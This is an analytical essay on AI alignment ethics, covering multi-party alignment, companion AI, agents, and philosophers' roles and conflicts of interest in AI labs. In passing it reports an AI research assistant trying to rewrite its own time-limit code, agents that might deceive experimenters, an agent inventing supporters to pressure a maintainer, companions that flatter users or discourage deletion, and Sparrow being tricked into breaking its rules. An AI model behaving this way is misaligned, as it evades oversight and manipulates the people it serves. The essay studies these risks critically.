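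The word "disproportionately" cannot settle this by itself. Gabriel and colleagues say that people need principles to decide what is proportionate, and that these should come from fair public deliberation. They also hold that some claims are rights, which an assistant must respect rather than simply weigh against other people's gains. For example, an assistant that learned a rival applicant was ill could not justify telling the landlord by pointing to how much Maya would save.

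The four-party account is therefore more useful for noticing who might lose than for deciding whether they should. In practice, developers make many of these decisions, often privately, when they choose the principles for training. The group expects people to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?" The group's answer relies on the same fair procedures as Gabriel's earlier work, so it has the same difficulties with who takes part and how to apply the result.

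Treating society as one party creates another problem. The group acknowledge that society "is not a monolith", and they leave the claims of different societies, animals and future generations for later work. But people's interests conflict even within one city. A cap on rents would help Maya once she had a lease, cost her landlord money, and perhaps hurt people still looking for a home if landlords let fewer flats, so an assistant could not serve "society" in that dispute without taking somebody's side.

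LaCroix (2026) makes such conflicts central in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He starts from the economic idea that problems can arise whenever one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). With AI, these problems have three sources. Designers may give the system a poor substitute for the real goal, people may be unable to see or check what it is doing, and the people whose goals matter may disagree. LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned only relative to somebody, and only to some degree. He calls complete alignment for every relevant party an incoherent idea when the system is sufficiently complex.

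He is right that the same deal can suit Maya and disappoint her landlord, but this does not refute the four-party account. Treating everyone fairly does not require giving everyone what they want, just as a court can be fair to both sides even though one of them loses.

LaCroix does add the importance of information, which the list of eight leaves out. Even an assistant with exactly the right goal may fail Maya if she can't check whether it got her a good price. But he groups developers and users together as "shareholders", a broad category that overlaps with the "stakeholders" whom a system affects. Although he allows that developers and users can want different things, grouping them makes it easier to overlook a developer who profits at users' expense.

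He also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because it had the narrow goal of predicting protein structures and few people had competing claims on it. A general assistant has neither advantage, so it is far harder to align.

### Human-like design and trust

A developer can favour itself over users without their noticing, and human-like design makes this easier. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that the assistant and its developer are on the user's side. A user may be right to trust an assistant to read a lease, but wrong to trust its choice of landlord if some landlords pay its developer. A warm voice, a name and a memory for personal details encourage the second kind of trust but are not evidence that it is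 deserved.

Developers add some of these features deliberately, while others come from the training text, since people wrote most of it. One analysis the group cite found that about a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained remarks that would make an AI sound human, such as a claim to have cried at a film. People who feel close to an assistant tend to tell it more about themselves, and may let it make decisions for them.

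That closeness also creates opportunities for manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses a person's reasoning. The group imagine a fitness assistant whose training rewards it for keeping users engaged. It might hide the risks of too much exercise, or play on users' worries about their bodies, until they injure themselves.

They recommend that developers make assistants disclose that they are AI, avoid designing them to create emotional dependence, and test whether they create it anyway. Users can also come to depend on an assistant for practical help. A visually impaired person, for example, might turn down a support programme because an assistant already guides them around the city, and then lose that help if the company withdraws the product. The group argue that a developer owes a duty of care to users who rely on its assistant in this way, which includes reducing the harm if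 it closes the service.

### Assistants that change what people want

Asking users whether they are satisfied will not always reveal these problems, because an assistant can influence their answers. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that alignment research has usually assumed people's preferences are stable and exist before they use a system. In a long relationship, the system may change both what people want and how they judge what they get. Socioaffective alignment means aligning AI with people's goals while accounting for how people and AI influence each other.

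They worry most about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to change a person's preferences or perceptions in ways that increase its short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. Suppose an AI companion earns a point whenever its user rates a conversation as good. At first the user likes seven in ten honest conversations and six in ten flattering ones. After months of flattery, they like only four in ten honest conversations but nine in ten flattering ones. Over a long enough period, the companion earns more points by flattering because it has changed the user's standard, which can happen without anyone intending it.

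Some of this already happens. Training models to maximise approval can make them flatter people, and chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to dissuade users from deleting it. But most experiments on how people relate to computers last a single session, so there is little evidence about long relationships. Some users say that companions relieve their loneliness. Lonely people also tend to become more attached, so finding that heavy users are lonely would not show that the companion made them lonely.

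Adults choose bad friends and partners all the time, and a company that limits their attachment to a chatbot may seem to be overruling them for their own good. Such protection can also hurt users. When Replika's developer introduced safety measures in 2023 that made its companions colder, users said they were heartbroken.

Gabriel and colleagues reply that they want to exclude clearly inappropriate relationships and let people decide for themselves what a good relationship is. In their view, an assistant should help people when they ask and in the way they expect. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues suggest that a companion could use evidence and argument to help someone change their habits, if that person wants this. A rule against designing for dependence also restricts the company more than the user.

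This is a good reply when a company covertly encourages attachment to sell subscriptions. It is less convincing when someone understands how an AI companion works and still wants to hear that it missed them. The 2024 report recommends especially strict protection for lonely people as well as children. The charge of paternalism is strongest for lonely adults, who can make their own choices and may have the most to gain from a companion.

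Kirk and colleagues propose helping users recognise patterns they would reject on reflection. But an AI companion may have influenced that reflection too, and Kirk and colleagues admit it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. What people say before they start using a companion, or after a long break from it, might be better evidence, although people also change their minds for good reasons.

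### When every user has an assistant

In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a post announcing the report, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) asked readers to imagine millions of assistants dealing with one another on people's behalf. Assistants that each serve their own user well could still produce a bad result together. Suppose Maya and a man called Sam each value a flat at £1,200 a month, and the landlord asks for £1,000. Each assistant can offer the asking rent or £50 more. The landlord accepts the higher offer, or tosses a coin if the offers are equal.

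| | Sam's assistant offers £1,000 | Sam's assistant offers £1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's assistant offers £1,000 | Each expects to gain £100 | Maya gains nothing, Sam gains £150 |
| Maya's assistant offers £1,050 | Maya gains £150, Sam gains nothing | Each expects to gain £75 |

Sam's and Maya's assistants each do better for their own user by offering more, whatever the other does. Both therefore offer £1,050, and each user can expect £75 instead of the £100 they could have had. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants might avoid such outcomes by making promises that others can verify. But the landlord gains £50 a month from the competition and would probably call a pact between the assistants price-fixing, so whether the result is bad for society depends on whose interests count.

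Interacting systems can also do damage that almost nobody wants. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars within 15 minutes, and many experts blame automated trading programs that reacted to one another's sales. The fall ended only after a safeguard paused the market, and the group want similar circuit breakers for assistants.

Testing one assistant in a laboratory would not reveal most of these effects. The group therefore propose testing what the system can do, how people respond to it, and what happens when many people use it. For misinformation, testers could count an assistant's false statements, measure how often users believe them, and track how far they spread. In 2024 most tests covered only the first of these, and the group found that adequate tests for manipulation and inappropriate relationships were scarce or missing. Wider testing costs more and can intrude on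 users' privacy. It would also miss some harms, so the group want developers to keep monitoring assistants after release.

### From assistants to agents

Companies were already selling agents to businesses when Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) published *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a comment in *Nature*. The comment keeps the main demand of the four-party account, that agents fit users' well-being and society's norms as well as the intentions of users and developers. Its examples are more practical. In one, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant fails to infer that only colleagues should see it. Asking more questions first would prevent such mistakes but make the assistant less convenient, so Gabriel and his colleagues suggest that it check with the user before high-stakes actions and keep a log of what it does.

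They also address the omission from the 2024 list. One AI research assistant tried to rewrite the code that imposed a time limit on it, and they warn that agents might deceive the people running experiments on them. They call for tests under realistic conditions, including long-term randomised trials, and for shared systems for reporting incidents. Regulators might also use agents to monitor other agents.

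As a starting point, they propose that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule would stop Maya's assistant from committing fraud, but it would allow a bidding war and much of what makes people dependent on an AI companion, because these are legal. They accept that the law sometimes doesn't cover a case or is unclear, and look to developers, users, policymakers and ethicists to work out better rules together.

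Suppose a user tells an agent to get some code accepted into a software project, and the agent invents several people who press the project's maintainer to accept it. On the four-party account, this would be misalignment even if the user got what they wanted, because the maintainer has a claim to fair treatment despite being neither the user nor the developer. The account does not explain what in the agent's training would lead it to do this.

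## Philosophers inside AI labs: the job, the route and the objections

Finding out why an agent invents supporters for its own code requires looking at how its developer trained it. Philosophers who work at AI labs can ask the engineers who trained it, and that access is a large part of the case for working there. The worry is that their employer decides what happens to their advice.

### What Gabriel's job consists of

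Some of Gabriel's work at DeepMind is conceptual, such as the 2020 paper that separated six meanings of alignment, and some of it catalogues risks. In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, a DeepMind team published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, with Laura Weidinger as first author and Gabriel as last. It describes 21 risks in six groups: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking with a human-like system, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. Gabriel has also worked with psychologists on experiments, including the one on the veil of ignorance, and led very large team reports.

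The acknowledgements of the 2020 paper give some idea of how he works. Gabriel thanks 21 people inside DeepMind, many of them technical researchers, 17 people outside it, and seminar audiences at five institutions. Two of the DeepMind people, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, wrote the definition of intelligence that the paper uses. Another, Jan Leike, had written that agents should act on the user's intentions, one of the alignment goals Gabriel finds inadequate. We can't tell from the acknowledgements what anyone changed, but his case against the simple thesis depends on details of how reward-maximising agents handle constraints, and a philosopher working alone could easily have got those wrong.

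Part of Gabriel's work on the 2024 report on assistants was bringing specialists together. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, published as Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), he describes a collaboration of almost two years. He, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling asked specialists to apply their knowledge to a world full of agents. They asked privacy researchers, for example, what privacy would look like when agents deal with one another on people's behalf.

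Publishing is only part of the job. According to a 2024 notice for a post on Gabriel's team at Google DeepMind, *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, the researcher would also help the company plan, develop and evaluate AI systems. Other posts are closer to product decisions. Google DeepMind's *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* writes guidelines on risks such as persuasion and personalisation. The company says these guidelines will keep its systems in line with its AI Principles.

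### Askell and Shevlin

Amanda Askell leads the team at Anthropic that trains Claude's character, and she wrote most of the constitution that the company released in January 2026. She also works on getting the model to understand that text, using reinforcement learning and AI-generated training examples. Her wording can therefore affect a product fairly directly, whereas Gabriel has to persuade somebody else first through his papers.

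Henry Shevlin joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 as a "Philosopher". He works on machine minds, relationships between people and AI, and human flourishing, according to his CV (Shevlin, 2026), and he has kept a post at Cambridge. Gabriel's 2024 report mostly put aside the topic of machine minds, since it assumed that assistants have no moral standing.

IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* presented the appointment as a major shift, with DeepMind bringing philosophy into its research instead of treating ethics as an external concern. By then Gabriel had worked there for almost nine years. DeepMind had also advertised an *Ethics Research Intern* post to philosophers, starting in May 2022. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* more accurately calls the role new, at least in its job title.

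IBTimes UK also quotes Tom McClelland, a Cambridge philosopher, who warns that companies may exploit the impossibility of proving consciousness to make outlandish claims about their products. A staff philosopher could help restrain such claims or make them sound more respectable, and it is too early to say which effect Shevlin's appointment will have.

### The route into a lab

| | Gabriel | Askell | Shevlin |
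|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Political philosophy, Oxford | How to compare worlds containing infinitely many people, New York University | Consciousness and short-term memory, City University of New York |
| Before the present job | Taught at Oxford and worked for the UN | Joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018, the year of her doctorate | Spent nine years at Cambridge, researching and teaching AI ethics |
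| Joined present lab | 2017 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Main work | Principles for AI and its effects on society | Claude's character and constitution | Machine minds and human-AI relationships |

Only Shevlin came from a job in AI ethics at a university. Newcomers now need more preparation than Gabriel's career suggests. The 2024 job notice for his team listed a doctorate in philosophy or another relevant field, influential publications on AI and society, and knowledge of the technical research. People straight from a doctorate were welcome to apply, as were professors. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a job researching life after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Applicants can have a doctorate in philosophy, but they also need two years' experience of machine learning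 or AI research, plus two years of research on a subject such as law, economics or people's relationships with AI.

Nobody seems to know how many philosophers have moved into AI labs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter asks for figures and dismisses talk of a "haemorrhaging" of philosophy departments, because there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) originally named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. It later added Harvey Lederman, who is joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character while continuing to teach. Readers supplied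 more names, but the profession still looks small. One reader who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics complained that most jobs at AI firms require programming.

Philosophers also hold AI posts outside the labs. Daily Nous lists Robert Long, who runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing, and Beba Cibralic, who works on AI governance at the RAND Corporation. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* recruited academic philosophers to work on conceptual problems about advanced AI. Others take piecework. Samuel Elgin, commenting on the Daily Nous list, says he gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and reports to the company on how well it reasoned.

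Universities are hiring as well. Charles Lassiter analysed philosophy job advertisements in *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*. More than 20% of them now mention AI, according to Leiter Reports' *the demand for philosophy of ai in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026). Leiter expects many weak appointments because few philosophers know the area well.

### What philosophers can change from inside

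Gabriel told Fry that his group began the assistants report after realising that developers would build agents on top of language models. The group wanted to work out the consequences and then "reason backwards" to decisions in the present. Early access should make this kind of planning possible, although outsiders who followed published research could also have guessed that agents were coming. Access matters more when a lab is testing something outsiders haven't seen.

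Among working systems, Gabriel's influence is clearest in Sparrow, a research chatbot that Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They trained it with 23 rules, including bans on threats and on pretending to be human, and drew on the 2021 catalogue of harms. Gabriel and Weidinger were among the paper's many authors. Testers who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule about 8% of the time. Anybody can read the rules and trace where they came from, but DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public.

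Evidence about the effect on products comes mostly from the companies. Google DeepMind's 2024 notice describes Gabriel's team as a partner of its research, safety and policy teams, but gives no example of a decision the team changed. The Fry interview names no feature that the report altered, though it is short and edited, so the omission is poor evidence that nothing changed. Google published the interview in a newsletter for users of its office software, beneath an introduction to its new agent products, which shows that ethics research can be useful for marketing even when readers can't tell what else it did.

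Askell's influence is easier to check, because people can read the constitution and see whether Claude behaves as it describes. But they can't retrain Claude on a different text, so they can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from her wording and how much from the rest of its training.

### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethics work to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing what it does. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, describes a doctoral student, "Adam", who joins a project with a large technology firm on government use of AI. The team promises to implement his recommendations but then argues them away or ignores them. The example is loosely based on other researchers' work. A firm may also create a post because it expects a scandal, and even the person who takes the post may be unable to see why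 it exists.

Sincerity is therefore a weak defence, because an ethicist may write excellent papers in good faith while the company benefits from having an ethicist and ignores the papers. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) goes further and places AI ethicists in a long line of philosophical "sell-outs" who used their skill in argument to defend the rich and powerful. That history is a reason to look closely at who pays for an argument, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong.

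In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agrees that companies have misused the word "ethics" to fight regulation. But she also objects to the opposite mistake of reducing moral philosophy to this misuse, which she calls "ethics bashing". She regards philosophy as a way of inquiring into what should be done, including whether a company should regulate itself at all, and a philosopher might well conclude that it should not.

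This is a good defence of philosophy, but when philosophers employed by a company ask whether it should regulate itself, the company can still decline to act on their answer. It would be more reassuring to have a public record of companies following costly recommendations from their ethics staff, but very little of that record exists.

Moving the work to a university doesn't remove the problem either. Paula Boddington, commenting on the article by Herzog and colleagues, recalls taking an ethics job on an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years ago. The research was already under way and she had basically nothing to do. She thinks the post was there to improve the project's chances of funding.

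### Employers, topics and mandates

A lab controls its philosophers' salaries and their access to its systems. Gabriel's 2020 paper declares no conflict of interest, although DeepMind employed him and had an obvious stake in how people think about alignment. The paper gives DeepMind as his address, so he did not hide the connection, but readers have reason to take it into account.

University ethicists also have ties to technology companies. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a market in which these companies buy ethics from university labs. Shevlin's CV lists a personal gift of $50,000 from Google in 2022, when he worked at Cambridge, for a project on language models and empathy. Such gifts don't necessarily change anyone's conclusions. Still, a professor with a permanent post can usually keep their salary after losing a company's goodwill, whereas the company's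 own employee may not.

Google gives its researchers some room to speak for themselves. Its researchers started the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the effects of advanced AI under a notice that they reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. The notice also means Google need not act on the essays.

An employer can also influence which questions people study. Herzog and colleagues distinguish this from ethics washing, because every paper may be honest and useful while awkward subjects go unstudied. For instance, research on how to use self-driving cars responsibly may crowd out the question of whether anyone needs them. Gabriel does end his 2020 paper by saying that the development of different forms of AI is not inevitable and that technologists must choose what to build and why. But most of his later work on assistants is about how companies should build them.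 That is a reasonable specialism for someone at a company that is going to build them anyway, though it leaves other people to argue that the company shouldn't build them.

Those who stay can answer that somebody worse would replace them. Herzog and colleagues reply that this reasoning could excuse taking part in almost anything, and that academics should agree on limits so that each knows the others will not cross them. That is the right remedy in principle, but it would be hard to enforce in a profession with far more PhDs than jobs. The replacement argument is also stronger for some tasks than others. Somebody less careful could do real damage writing Claude's constitution, but nobody has to write a favourable foreword for a surveillance project.

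Even completely independent philosophers would face the objection that they have no mandate to choose values for the public. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue that alignment turns the political question of who decides how people should live with AI into an ethical and technical one. In their view, this hides the power of those who decide and keeps the question out of democratic debate.

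Gabriel's own case for fair procedures starts from a similar worry. But a lab that trains a model before such procedures exist still has to decide how the model should behave. If the philosophers left, engineers and managers would make those choices with no better mandate. A philosopher can at least write the choices down and give reasons that other people can challenge, as Askell has done. The danger is that a doctorate in ethics makes a company's decision look more authoritative than it is.

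Harcourt (2026) adds in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can become a way for people to avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. That is fair to a point, although, unlike the companies, most people never had a chance to comment on the rules.

### What ethics workers report

The best-known study of this work inside companies predates the recent hiring of philosophers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars, and interviewed 25 people. Most had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, as engineers, researchers or programme managers. The team had contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

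The ethics workers said that colleagues were friendly and often keen to help, but their recommendations still met obstacles. Companies organised work around product launches, so an ethical problem that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Managers rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Because ethics staff had little formal authority, they relied on working relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. People who raised concerns took considerable personal risks, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

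Ali and colleagues use the term decoupling for a mismatch between a company's stated policies, its daily practice and the results. Unlike ethics washing, it can happen without anyone intending it. The refusals make it hard to know how typical the interviews were. Disappointed people may have been keener to talk, but those with the most serious complaints may have signed the strictest agreements. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research.

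A newer review suggests that some of this has improved. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) examined 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. They found that awareness had grown, ethics work had become more professional and routine, and companies used more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still often lacked training and organisational support, and the tools often didn't suit the particular products they worked on.

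Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though the findings are unflattering to industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% included participants in the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia. The review is therefore good evidence of what mostly Western practitioners experience, but much weaker evidence of whether their work makes products better. It also does not single out philosophers.

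### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published its AI Principles. These listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The revised principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights.

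That change leaves Google to judge each case, whereas the old list told outsiders what it would refuse to do. A philosopher could still defend the change, since democracies may have good reasons to arm themselves and a complete ban ignores differences between weapons. Gabriel was closer than most ethicists to the people who announced it, since Hassabis runs the lab where he works and Manyika is among those he thanked in 2020. The announcement did not say what advice the company's ethics researchers had given, and they may have objected, agreed or had no say. The episode does show that Google could drop a published ethical commitment when it no longer wanted to keep it.

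Anthropic, by contrast, refused in 2026 to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane cites this as a sign that ethical questions about AI are no longer merely academic, but warns that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it. The refusal shows that a lab can keep to a limit under pressure from a powerful customer, but not that philosophers were the reason. Anthropic's leaders could also change their minds, as Google's did.

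### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

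The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to protect some information, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the penalty, and had an interest in what an evaluator learned about it. Philosophers at labs are in a similar position whenever their work depends on telling outsiders something their employer wants to keep private. Clear written terms on what staff may share with an evaluator, and an independent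 person to hear disputes, would protect them better than a general promise of freedom to disagree.
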